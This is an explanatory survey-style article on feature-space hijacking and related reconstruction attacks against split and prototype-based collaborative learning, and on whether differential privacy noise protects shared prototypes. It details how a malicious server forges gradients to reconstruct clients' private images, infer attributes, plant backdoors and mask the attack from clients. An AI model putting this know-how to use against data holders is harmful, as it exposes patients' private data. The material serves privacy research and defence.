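# Feature-space hijacking attacks on collaborative learning, and whether differential privacy noise on shared prototypes blocks them

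## What the parties share in federated, split and prototype-based learning

In collaborative learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together while keeping their raw data to themselves. They still have to exchange something computed from the data, and a feature-space hijacking attack exploits that exchange. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) introduced the attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*. A dishonest server sends a client false training signals, which push the client's part of the network into producing outputs that the server can decode into the client's private inputs. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Federated Domain Adaptation with Multi-Domain Prototype-Based Federated Fine-Tuning*, used the same name for a weaker attack on prototypes. A network turns each item of a client's data into a list of numbers, and a prototype is usually the average of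 these lists for one class. The attacker holds a prototype and searches for an input that would produce the same numbers, so "prototype inversion" is a clearer name. As a standard defence, clients add random noise to their prototypes before uploading them. They add enough to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how far a released result can depend on any one record.

A group of hospitals may want to train a classifier for retinal photographs, but no single hospital has enough images, and health-privacy law restricts pooling them. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) considers this kind of case. In the network the hospitals train, an encoder turns a photograph into a feature vector, and the remaining layers turn that vector into a diagnosis. The design of the collaborative learning system determines what each hospital shares.

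### Model updates and per-image features

In federated learning, the server keeps a master copy of the whole network. Each hospital downloads it, trains it for one or more steps on its own photographs, and sends back either the new weights or the accumulated gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. The server combines these to update the master copy, and the cycle repeats. The photographs stay at the hospitals, but the server and all the hospitals know the architecture and the weights at every step. The size of each upload grows in proportion to the number of weights. Hospitals can add a secure aggregation protocol so that the server cannot tell one hospital's gradients from another's.

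Split learning cuts the network in two. The hospital runs the encoder *f*, the server runs the rest, *s*, and the full model is *s*(*f*(*x*)). The hospitals agree on the architecture among themselves and tell the server only what it needs for its own part. One training step then goes like this:

1. The hospital takes a batch of photographs *x* with labels *y*, computes the features *z* = *f*(*x*), and sends *z* and *y* to the server. These are the intermediate features, which the literature often calls smashed data.
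2. The server runs *s* on *z*, compares the predictions with *y* to get a loss *L*, and updates the weights of *s*.
3. The server sends back *g* = ∂*L*/∂*z*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features.
4. The hospital uses *g* to update the encoder's weights θ by the chain rule, with a learning rate η:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} g$$

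The server returns only *g*. The hospital never sees *s* and, in this version, does not compute *L*. It multiplies whatever *g* it receives into its own update, so a server that sends a different *g* trains the hospital's encoder for a different purpose, which is how the hijacking attack works.

The labels are diagnoses, which are themselves sensitive, and the basic protocol sends all of them to the server. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore proposed a U-shaped variant in which the hospital also runs the network's final layers. The server sends the output of its last layer to the hospital, which runs the final layers and computes the loss without sharing the labels. The hospital then sends a gradient to the server, which back-propagates it through its own layers and returns the gradient at the first cut, as before. The server still receives the features of every photograph, and the encoder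 still learns from a gradient that the server supplies.

In the original protocol, several hospitals take turns training the encoder for one or more steps and passing it to the next hospital, so they see one another's encoder weights but the server does not. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a parallel version, splitfed learning, in which the hospitals average their encoders through a second server. The second server is needed because a single server would hold both *f* and *s*, which the protocol keeps apart.

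Split learning appeals because it reduces the computation each client must do. Vepakomma and colleagues reported 0.1548 teraflops per client for split learning against 29.4 for federated learning, with 100 clients training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Whether it also saves bandwidth depends on the number of clients. On the related CIFAR-100 benchmark, split learning needed 6 gigabytes per client against 3 for federated learning with 100 clients, and 1.2 against 2.4 with 500. But split learning exposes data in a different way, because it sends the server a separate vector for each photograph, whereas a federated update mixes the effects of many.

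### One vector per class

Prototype-based learning sends much less. Tan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *FedProto*, had each client upload only a mean feature vector for each class it holds. If client *i* has the encoder $f_i$ and holds *n* examples of class *j*, numbered $x_1$ to $x_n$, its prototype for that class is

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{f_i(x_1) + f_i(x_2) + \cdots + f_i(x_n)}{n}$$

If a hospital has three photographs of a disease, with features (2, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 1), it uploads their average, (3, 1). Real feature vectors are longer but are averaged the same way.

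A round of FedProto starts with the server's current global prototypes, one per class. Each client trains its own network to minimise its classification error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, on the distance between its prototypes and the global ones. The penalty pulls the clients towards a common feature space. Each client then uploads its new prototypes, and the server averages them class by class, weighting each client by its number of examples. (Tan and colleagues' printed formula also divides by the number of contributing clients, which looks like a mistake, since the weights already sum to one.) The server sends these averages to the clients as the global prototypes for the next round. To classify a photograph, a client computes its feature vector and picks the class with the nearest prototype.

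Because no one averages weights, clients can use different architectures and need not hold the same classes. They also exchange much less data. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, each class's prototype has 50 numbers, while the network has 21,500 parameters. In an experiment with 20 clients and about three classes per client, FedProto averaged 97.13 per cent test accuracy, against 95.04 per cent for FedAvg, the standard federated method that averages weights.

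Tan and colleagues also claimed a privacy benefit, arguing that averaging low-dimensional features is irreversible and that attackers cannot reconstruct raw data from prototypes without access to the local models. Both arguments depend on conditions that a deployment may not meet. When a hospital has one photograph of a rare disease, the "average" is that photograph's feature vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning*, warn that prototypes from small samples can closely resemble individual examples. Averaging over many photographs discards information, but it guarantees no limit on what remains. As Sk, Hossain and Shawon (2026) write in *FedDP-PALD*, "Compactness alone gives no formal protection."

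The argument that relies on local models being secret is weaker in newer systems. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the server gives all clients the same pretrained image encoder so that their prototypes lie in one feature space. A curious server therefore has the encoder from the start.

The meaning of "prototype" has also broadened. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a client may upload class means, several cluster centres per class, or a random selection of individual feature vectors. These individual vectors are a sample of intermediate features, and averaging does not protect them.

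Designs also differ in what clients send with their prototypes and who receives them. *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoFSSL, a method for clients whose data are mostly unlabelled. Each client uploads its model weights and prototypes, and the server passes the prototypes of selected "helper" clients to other clients, which use them to guess labels. Other clients therefore see an individual client's prototypes. In FedProto, they see only the average for each class, unless a single client holds that class and the global prototype is that client's own.

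### Who might attack, and what they want

The server is the most obvious potential attacker because it receives every upload. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses the data it receives. In split learning, it would return correct gradients and secretly keep the features. A malicious server departs from the protocol, for example by returning gradients unrelated to diagnosis.

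Participants can misbehave in the same two ways. A hospital can study what the server sends, or it can upload false updates, features or prototypes. Pasquini and colleagues adapted an earlier attack on federated learning to show that a malicious client in split learning can recover examples typical of other clients' private data, even when the server is honest. Outside eavesdroppers are a smaller worry because encryption in transit protects against them, but it doesn't protect the data from the server, which is the intended recipient.

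Whether a defence works depends on these assumptions. Wang and colleagues test their defence against attackers who can see the uploaded prototypes, either a server that follows the protocol or an eavesdropper. Pasquini and colleagues assume a dishonest server that can break the protocol. A defence that works against the first kind of attacker may be useless against the second.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference among the privacy attacks on machine learning, and treats model poisoning separately. For the hospitals, reconstruction means that someone obtains a patient's retinal photograph. Property inference reveals an attribute, such as the patient's sex, or the share of patients with some trait. Membership inference reveals whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which gives away the diagnosis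 if the data come from patients with one disease. A poisoner wants to control the model so that it fails or misbehaves in a chosen way. The original hijacking attack does not fit neatly into one category, since the server takes control of the client's encoder to reconstruct its inputs.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy applies to a randomised procedure *M*, such as "average these feature vectors and add noise". Two datasets are adjacent if one can be turned into the other by a small change, here the replacement of one record. In the form that Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, use, *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of adjacent datasets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

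$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Replacing one patient's photograph can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 in their main experiments.

The value of ε limits how confident an attacker can become about what the dataset contains. Suppose δ is zero and the attacker initially thinks it equally likely that the dataset contains a certain photograph or a certain substitute. After seeing the output, the attacker's confidence in the right answer can rise to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5 per cent for ε = 0.1, 73 per cent for ε = 1 and 99.97 per cent for ε = 8. At ε = 8, the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing, although a real attack may achieve far less than the bound permits.

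The amount of noise a result needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the furthest a single record can move it in the worst case over all adjacent datasets. For raw feature vectors, the sensitivity may have no limit, because an encoder can produce an arbitrarily long vector for an unusual photograph. The client can limit it by clipping, which shrinks any vector longer than a threshold *R* to length *R* and leaves the others unchanged. Replacing one clipped vector can then shift the sum for a class by at most 2*R*, and the mean of *n* vectors by at most 2*R*/*n*. The client has to clip before averaging, because otherwise one extreme record could still move the mean a long way.

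The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate of the result, with standard deviation σ times the sensitivity. The noise multiplier σ determines the strength of the privacy guarantee for a single release. For the same ε, a prototype released once from a large class needs less noise than one from a small class, because averaging over more examples lowers the sensitivity.

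Wang and colleagues observe that earlier defences for prototypes often skipped clipping or full privacy accounting. Defences that skip either step add noise that may well hinder an attacker, but they have no formal guarantee of differential privacy.

Where the differential privacy guarantee holds, the bound for each record stays the same whatever the recipient does with the noisy prototypes. A server can average them, train on them or run an inversion attack on them without weakening it. But the guarantee only limits the influence of one record, so facts about the whole class remain visible by design. If most of a hospital's patients share some trait, replacing one of them barely changes the prototype, and noise scaled to one record will not reliably hide the trait.

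### One record or a whole hospital

The inequality leaves the unit of data undefined. Adjacent datasets differ in a single photograph under record-level privacy, and in everything one client holds under client-level privacy, which many authors call user-level.

Client-level privacy makes sense for phones, because each client is a person. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) argue in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* that it suits hospitals badly, because a hospital's dataset belongs to many patients, each of whom needs individual protection. It also requires much more noise when the hospital adds the noise itself. Replacing all *n* photographs in a class can move the mean by up to 2*R*, while replacing one can move it by up to 2*R*/*n*. With 100 photographs in the class, the average in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the same σ requires 100 times as much noise. A trusted server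 can reduce this noise by averaging across thousands of phones before adding it, which a handful of hospitals cannot do.

Record-level privacy gives weaker protection to people who have more than one record. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) assumes that each person has at most one record across all the institutions, but notes that this fails if, for example, a student enrols twice at the same school. If a patient has five photographs and δ is zero, the bound for all five together is 5ε rather than the stated ε. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, recommends user-level or larger units whenever possible for similar reasons, but notes that very large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

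Papers on prototypes commonly claim "local" differential privacy when the client adds the noise before uploading. In the standard sense, which OpenDP's *The Local Model* sets out, each user adds noise to their own data before anyone collects it. For the hospitals, that would mean patients adding noise to their own photographs before giving them to the doctor. Wang and colleagues use the term differently. Their adjacent datasets differ by one sample within a client's dataset, and the client sees all its samples without noise. Lowy and Razaviyayn call this arrangement inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is an institution such as a hospital. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) points out that the two notions coincide only when each silo has a single record.

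The difference shows up in whom a patient has to trust:

| Kind of guarantee | What it protects | Who usually adds the noise | Whom the patient must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, in the standard sense | One person's data | The patient | Nobody |
| "Local" in prototype papers | One record in a client's dataset | The hospital | Their own hospital |
| Client-level | A client's whole dataset | The server | Their own hospital, the server and the other hospitals |
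| Central | One record in the combined data | The server | Their own hospital, the server and the other hospitals |

The second row is a sensible compromise for hospitals that distrust the server. But Lowy and Razaviyayn require the inequality to hold for the full transcript of messages that a hospital sends, so adding noise to one kind of message is not enough if the hospital sends another kind without it.

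In FedDP-PALD, hospitals with chest X-rays and heart recordings first train a shared encoder by federated learning, then release noisy prototypes. Sk and colleagues state that their formal guarantee covers the released prototype means but not the earlier model updates, so a server curious about a patient could study the updates instead. Adding noise only to the prototypes in ProtoFSSL would leave the same gap, because clients also share model weights. In FedProto, clients upload only prototypes computed from their data, so noise on the prototypes would cover everything they upload, provided the privacy accounting includes every round. Ordinary split learning has no prototypes to add noise to, and the server receives the features of each photograph directly.

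A reported ε means little unless the reader knows which released object the noise is added to and who sees that object without noise.

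## How a malicious server takes over the client's features in split learning

In split learning the server receives a feature vector for every photograph, but it can't turn the vectors back into pictures by ordinary model inversion. That requires a copy of the encoder, or at least the ability to feed it chosen inputs and see the outputs, and split learning gives the server neither. In the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA) of Pasquini and colleagues, the server instead trains the hospital's encoder to produce features that the server can already decode.

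### What the server has to know

The server needs to know very little about the hospital. It does not know the architecture or weights of the encoder *f*, or even the task, which could be diagnosing eye disease or estimating a patient's age. It knows the shape of the feature vectors because the hospital sends them.

The server needs a public dataset, $X_{pub}$, from the same domain as the private data, $X_{priv}$. To attack hospitals that hold retinal photographs, for example, it needs other retinal photographs, but these can be unlabeled and don't have to show any of the hospitals' patients. FSHA works without private inputs paired with their features. Some earlier work assumed a stronger attacker who had obtained such pairs and could use them to train a decoder directly to reconstruct the inputs from the features.

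Yao and Li (2024), in *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, dispute this assumption and exclude attacks that train a decoder on similar data. They argue that if the attacker already knows content similar to the private dataset, privacy is already lost. That may be right for a company's internal documents, but it is less convincing for medical images, since someone can know what retinas look like in general and still know nothing about a particular patient's. Pasquini and colleagues tested how closely the public data must resemble the private data.

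### Steering the encoder

The server discards its half of the original model and trains three networks of its own:

- The pilot encoder, $\tilde f$, turns an image into a feature vector of the same shape as the hospital's.
- The decoder, $\tilde f^{-1}$, turns a feature vector back into an image.
- The discriminator, *D*, takes a feature vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for the pilot's features and low for the hospital's.

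The attack has a setup phase, in which the server steers the hospital's encoder, and an inference phase, in which it decodes the features. Each iteration of the setup phase starts like honest training, with the hospital sending the features *f*(*X*<sub>priv</sub>) of a batch of photographs. The server then draws a batch of public images and updates the pilot and the decoder to reduce

$$L_{\text{auto}} = d\big(\tilde f^{-1}(\tilde f(X_{pub})),\; X_{pub}\big)$$

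where *d* is a distance between images, here the mean squared error. A pair of networks trained to reproduce its own input in this way is an autoencoder. This loss gives the server a feature space that it can decode. It involves no private data, so the server could do this part in advance, and Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, describe the attack that way. Pasquini and colleagues train the autoencoder alongside everything else.

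Next, the server updates the discriminator to reduce

$$L_D = \log\big(1 - D(\tilde f(X_{pub}))\big) + \log D(f(X_{priv}))$$

The first term falls when *D* scores the pilot's features high, and the second falls when it scores the hospital's features low. The loss is about −1.4 if *D* outputs 0.5 for everything, and about −4.6 if it outputs 0.9 for the pilot's features and 0.1 for the hospital's. Minimizing this loss trains *D* to measure how far the hospital's features still are from the pilot's.

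The third loss is for the hospital's encoder:

$$L_f = \log\big(1 - D(f(X_{priv}))\big)$$

It falls as *D* scores the private features more highly, so reducing it trains the encoder to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for the pilot's. The server can't change the encoder's weights itself. It works out how *L*<sub>f</sub> depends on the features and returns that gradient in place of the honest one. For a single feature vector *z*, the forged gradient is

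$$g_{\text{forged}} = \frac{\partial L_f}{\partial z} = -\frac{1}{1-D(z)}\,\frac{\partial D(z)}{\partial z}$$

The server needs only *z*, which the hospital sent, and *D*, which the server trained, to calculate the forged gradient. The hospital applies the chain rule to this gradient and updates its weights, which moves its features in the direction that raises *D*(*z*). The chain rule also needs ∂*z*/∂θ, the effect of each weight on the features. The server could not compute this without knowing the encoder, but the hospital computes it as a normal part of training. The server therefore does not need to know the encoder's architecture, although Pasquini and colleagues found that the attack ran significantly faster when the pilot resembled the hospital's encoder.

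As written, the third loss usually gives the encoder the least guidance when it is furthest from the target. A discriminator usually computes a raw score *h*(*z*) and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, so the forged gradient equals −*D*(*z*) times the slope of *h*. If the hospital's features are easy to recognise and *D*(*z*) is 0.01, the hospital receives only a hundredth of that slope. In their experiments, Pasquini and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss, which works with the raw score and avoids this shrinkage, and added a penalty that stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply. They report that this made the attack much more stable and sped up the encoder's convergence.

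### From matched features to photographs

After enough iterations, the hospital's features occupy the same region as the pilot's, and the server applies its decoder to them:

$$\tilde X_{priv} = \tilde f^{-1}(f(X_{priv}))$$

The server ends up with an approximation of each photograph in the batch. Because the hospital sends one vector per photograph, the server also knows which hospital each reconstruction came from. Earlier attacks on collaborative learning did not always reveal this.

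It isn't obvious that this should work. Ideally, the server would train *f*(*x*) to equal $\tilde f(x)$ for every private photograph *x*, but it does not have *x*. The discriminator can only compare collections of features, and two encoders can produce identical collections while mapping the same image to different features. For example, if images have one pixel whose brightness *b* varies evenly between 0 and 1, the pilot could output *b* while the hospital's encoder outputs 1 − *b*. Their outputs would have the same distribution, so no discriminator could tell them apart, and the decoder would return the negative of every image.

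Photographs are less symmetrical than that, so they allow fewer wrong matches. The encoders in the experiments were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and tend to keep each part of a picture in its place. That probably rules out many of the remaining wrong matches. Pasquini and colleagues also kept the pilot shallow to give the encoder a smooth, easily learned target. These factors don't guarantee a correct match, and the evidence that the attack works is experimental.

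Rearranging the clients does not prevent the attack. In the U-shaped protocol, the server sends arbitrary inputs to the hospital's final layers, ignores the gradient that comes back, and sends the forged gradient to the encoder. Having many hospitals does not help either. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that when hospitals take turns, the encoder learns as it would from a single client holding all the data. In splitfed learning, where the hospitals train in parallel, the attack may even work better, because the server receives more features at once and can train its discriminator more smoothly.

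### What the experiments recovered

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Omniglot (handwritten characters), and CelebA (celebrity photographs). The simulated client held each dataset's training images, and the server held the validation images. Because both sets come from the same collection, the server had close to the best public data an attacker could hope for. The researchers resized the images to 32 by 32 pixels, or 64 by 64 for faces.

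The attack needed about 1,000 setup iterations to reconstruct the digits and clothing accurately, about 2,000 for Omniglot, and about 3,000 for CelebA. The Omniglot result is the most informative of the four because the dataset has 1,623 classes with only a few examples of each. A decoder that had just memorised typical members of each class would have done badly on it.

They also varied how much of the network the client ran, from one to four residual blocks (groups of convolutional layers with a shortcut from input to output). Deeper encoders took longer to hijack, but the final reconstruction error hardly differed. This result weakens the common advice that clients should keep more layers because features further from the input reveal less. The advice is more reasonable when the training is honest, because an encoder learning to diagnose a disease can discard details that don't affect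 the diagnosis. Hijacking trains the encoder for a different objective, which doesn't reward discarding those details.

The server can also prolong training until its reconstructions are good enough, by misreporting the validation error that clients use to decide when to stop. It has less control over the optimiser, because clients in a real deployment choose their own settings. In the experiments, the client's encoder had a learning rate of 0.00001, at most a tenth of the discriminator's. An encoder that learned much faster might be harder for the discriminator to follow.

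### How good the public data has to be

A real attacker may not have images from the same collection, so Pasquini and colleagues also gave the server worse data:

| Private data | Server's public data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | UTKFace, with faces from newborns to 116-year-olds and a wider ethnic mix | Error almost as low as with CelebA's own validation images |
| UTKFace | CelebA | Almost the same performance, including on infants and greyscale pictures, which CelebA lacks |
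| MNIST | MNIST with one digit removed | Error usually only slightly higher for the missing digit |
| TinyImageNet, with 200 classes of everyday images | STL-10, with 10 classes of animals and vehicles | Broadly successful reconstructions, with altered colours and missing details |
| HAM10000, with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions | ISIC-2016, with 900 less varied ones | Successful reconstructions after 2,000 iterations |

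The MNIST test ran ten attacks, each with 15,000 setup iterations and a different digit missing from the server's training data. With no 7s in that data, for example, the server could still reconstruct the client's 7s from strokes learned from other digits. Zero had a clearly higher error than the other digits, and Pasquini and colleagues suggest that its shape is hard to build from theirs. The reconstructed zeros in their examples are still accurate.

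The skin photograph results matter most for hospitals because they show that an attacker may need only a small public collection, less than a tenth the size of the private one. Pasquini and colleagues add that the recovered images could be used to re-identify patients. This seems plausible for some kinds of medical image, but they did not test it, and a close-up of a mole is less recognisable than a face. The evidence for this pair of datasets, and for TinyImageNet, also consists of sample pictures, whereas the tests on faces and digits include measured errors.

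All these public sets share a domain with the private data, even when they lack most of its content. About 95 per cent of TinyImageNet's classes do not appear in STL-10, but both contain ordinary colour photographs. The results don't show that the attack would work with public data from a different domain, such as pictures of cats used to attack retinal photographs.

### Extracting one attribute

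For property inference, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the decoder with a classifier, *C*, that predicts the chosen attribute. The server trains the pilot and the classifier together on public images with known labels *Y*<sub>pub</sub>, reducing

$$L_{\text{att}} = \text{CE}\big(C(\tilde f(X_{pub})),\; Y_{pub}\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. The discriminator and the forged gradient stay as before. They push the hospital's encoder into a feature space that the server has arranged around the chosen attribute, and the server then applies *C* to the hospital's features.

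The classifier is a single linear layer, kept as simple as possible so that the pilot has to place men and women on opposite sides of a flat boundary. A more powerful classifier could identify the attribute even if the features weren't separated this way. Once the hospital's features match the pilot's, the same boundary should separate men and women in the hospital's data.

The attack inferred the gender label with more than 90 per cent accuracy across different combinations of CelebA and UTKFace as private and public data, and it needed fewer iterations than full reconstruction. Unlike reconstruction, it requires the server to have labelled public data. But the task is easier because the server only has to get each image into the right part of the feature space and can tolerate other errors.

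The same method works with more than two categories. The AT&T dataset has ten photographs of each of 40 people, and the server tried to identify the person behind each feature vector. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The attack reached perfect accuracy within a few iterations, though the dataset is small and its frontal portraits are uniform. The server's labels covered the same 40 people, so the attack was recognising people whose photographs the attacker already had. A server could use it to find out whether a known person's images were passing through the system.

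Erdoğan and colleagues describe how other researchers also used the method to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify any image containing a hidden trigger, such as a small white square. The attacker trains the pilot both to do the real task and to mark images that contain the trigger. Once the client's encoder matches the pilot, the encoder marks those images too. According to Erdoğan and colleagues, every hijacking attack published by 2023 relied on matching the client's features to those of a network the attacker controls. The attacks differ mainly in what the attacker trains that network to do.

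### Why the hospital can't check what it is learning

In split learning, a hospital holds only the encoder, so it cannot run the whole network on new examples to check whether the diagnoses are improving. Nothing in the protocol proves that the gradient it receives came from a diagnostic error.

Pasquini and colleagues describe a version of the attack that also works against the U-shaped protocol, where the hospital computes the loss itself and can check whether it falls. The server trains an additional network to turn the hospital's features into inputs from which the hospital's final layers can predict the labels correctly. The hospital sees its loss fall, but its encoder still receives gradients only from the discriminator. This should work in many cases, since features that preserve a whole photograph will usually preserve the signs of disease in it.

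Most methods of detecting the attack rely on the fact that the forged loss ignores the labels, so the gradients do not respond to them as honest gradients would. Detection aside, Pasquini and colleagues see no way to stop the server from controlling the encoder's training without redesigning the protocol. For instance, a penalty that discourages features from resembling the inputs fails because the server can outweigh it.

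Khan, Budzys and Michalas (2024), in *Make Split, not Hijack*, propose a redesign in which the client masks its features before sending them to two servers that compute on the masked values. Neither the discriminator nor the decoder would then receive usable input. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, keep the original protocol and run the attack against a client that trains with a differentially private optimiser.

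### An encoder that resisted

Pasquini and colleagues tested convolutional encoders with residual blocks. In *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024), Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and confirmed that it reconstructs the images when the client uses this kind of encoder. When they gave the client an encoder made of one or more dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, the attack failed completely. They tried several architectures for the attacker's networks, including dense ones, but none helped.

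Their explanation starts from a client with a single linear layer. Write the private inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the client's weights as *W*, so that the server receives *XW*. Now imagine a second client whose inputs have been rotated by an orthogonal matrix *U*, giving *XU*, and whose weights start at *U*<sup>⊤</sup>*W*. It sends

$$(XU)(U^{\top}W) = XW$$

which is exactly what the first client sends. Suppose the server returns any gradient *G*, honest or forged, and the clients take a step of size γ. The second client's weights become

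$$U^{\top}W - \gamma (XU)^{\top}G = U^{\top}\big(W - \gamma X^{\top}G\big)$$

The second client's new weights are still the first client's new weights multiplied by *U*<sup>⊤</sup>, so the two clients send identical features throughout training. Without prior information about what the inputs should look like, the server can't determine which dataset is real.

The proof doesn't rule out FSHA, because the server has public data that shows roughly what the private inputs should look like. If the inputs are faces, the server can reject a rotated version, which looks like static. Semenov and colleagues hypothesize that a similar ambiguity arises inside a deeper client, where the server has no examples of the intermediate values, and they support this with experiments. A convolutional layer leaves less room for this ambiguity, because most of its connections are fixed at zero and a general rotation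 would make them nonzero.

The attack failed in the adversarial training. The autoencoder still reproduced public images as accurately as before, so the server's target space was fine, but the client's encoder mapped images of all classes to a few spots in the feature space, and the decoder returned pictures from only a few classes. This is a familiar problem in training networks against a discriminator, and a more skilful attacker might get past it. I would be wary of treating dense layers as a defence based on two simple datasets, but the result weakens the claim that the client's architecture doesn't matter.

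Dense layers can also reduce accuracy. In Semenov and colleagues' comparisons, networks with a dense client scored 98.42 per cent on MNIST, against 98.68 for those with a convolutional client, and 88.31 against 89.23 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, an architecture with dense layers scored 89.29 per cent against 93.61.

### What the attack costs the server, and larger models

The server has to break the protocol at every step of the setup phase, and the hospital could keep and examine each forged gradient. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, calls FSHA powerful but easier to detect than passive attacks by an honest-but-curious server. FSHA's need for public data is not unusual, since passive attacks typically need access to the client's model, an auxiliary dataset that matches the private one, or a strong generative model of the inputs.

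Hijacking also means that the hospitals don't get the model they wanted. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that FSHA separates the training from the intended task, which makes it vulnerable to detection. Yao and Li leave manipulated gradients out of their tests because they think the damage to the model would be easy to notice. Pasquini and colleagues think a hospital would struggle to notice, because it can't run the full model during training. Both views could be right at different times. A hospital that eventually receives a useless classifier will know something went wrong, but by then the server may have its photographs.

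There is little evidence from larger models. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* does not mark FSHA as an attack designed for large language models or tested on them, though it describes FSHA's core idea as transferable in theory. Yao and Li worked with GPT-2, OPT, Llama and Qwen, but against an honest-but-curious server running a different attack, UnSplit, which searches for an input and encoder weights that together reproduce the features. UnSplit succeeded only in the first iteration, with GPT-2 and a single transformer layer on the client. Their conclusion that split learning can protect private text therefore does not extend to a server that forges gradients.

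Most attacks on larger image models reconstruct inputs without hijacking the training. *DRAG* notes that most earlier reconstruction attacks targeted small convolutional classifiers, and it attacks foundation models in split inference, where the client and server run a trained model together. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs images from the features of ResNet-50, Swin-B and DINOv2. These attacks show that features from larger models can reveal their inputs, but not whether a server could steer such a model's encoder into a feature space of its choosing.

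In some newer systems, the server would have little control over the client's features. StreamSL, one of the systems in the 2026 survey, freezes the client's layers, so the client sends features and never waits for a gradient. Others let clients train on a loss they compute locally. Their designers wanted to save time and bandwidth, but these systems also avoid this attack because the client doesn't learn from the server's gradients. Many systems for language models fall in between, with the client training only small add-on modules while the original weights stay fixed. How far a forged gradient could move the features through those modules is an open question.

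In *Towards Privacy Preserving Split Learning for ControlNet*, Yao (2025) also removed the server's gradients from a system for fine-tuning image generators. Most existing attacks were ineffective against this system, but two remained a threat and required further defences.

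## Quieter attacks by the server, and what clients can detect

A server can avoid the evidence that hijacking leaves by training the agreed model honestly and analysing the features in the background. Honestly trained features still reveal a good deal about the inputs, according to 2020 experiments cited in *Oops!… They Stole it Again* (2025), a survey of attacks on split learning. But the server did not shape this feature space, so it has no decoder for it. Most of the attacks below therefore build an approximate copy of the hospital's encoder, and they differ in what the server must know to do so.

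### Guessing the image and the encoder together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assumed that the server knows the encoder's architecture but not its weights, and has no images resembling the private ones. This is plausible if the server belongs to a researcher who designed the network for the hospitals. For each private photograph *x*, the server starts with a random image $\hat x$ and a copy of the encoder, $\hat f$, with random weights. It then alternates between two searches:

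$$\hat x \leftarrow \arg\min_{\hat x}\; \text{MSE}\big(\hat f(\hat x),\, f(x)\big) + \lambda\,\text{TV}(\hat x)$$

$$\hat f \leftarrow \arg\min_{\hat f}\; \text{MSE}\big(\hat f(\hat x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first search changes the image to bring its features closer to those the hospital sent, measured by the mean squared error (MSE). The second changes the copy's weights for the same purpose. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth images. Changing the image and the weights in a single step often worked badly. Recovering one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

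The tests used small networks, cut after each of the first six layers. Against a trained encoder, the error between the recovered and original images averaged 0.084 on MNIST, 0.149 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.083 on CIFAR-10. Against an untrained encoder it was 0.097, 0.189 and 0.089, so the features leak information from the first training batch onward. On MNIST, UnSplit performed about as well as the hijacking attack until the hijacker had run roughly 1,000 setup iterations.

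The server also gets a usable copy of the encoder. When the client ran one layer, the copied model classified 97.45 per cent of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the original. On CIFAR-10, it classified 58.03 per cent correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the original. When the client ran six layers, the copied model's accuracy fell to 63.3 per cent on MNIST and 18.54 per cent on CIFAR-10.

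A second UnSplit attack recovers hidden labels when the client keeps only the network's last layer. The server tries every possible label in its own copy of that layer and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the gradient the client sent. This recovered the correct label every time. The U-shaped protocol therefore needs more than one layer after the second cut to protect the diagnoses, though later attacks also succeeded against clients that kept more layers.

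UnSplit's weakness is that many combinations of image and encoder produce the same features, as Semenov and colleagues proved for a linear client. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), Zhu, Luo and colleagues ran UnSplit against ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier, and got no recognisable images at any of the points where they split the network. The attack also took more than an hour per training batch.

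### Training an imitation encoder

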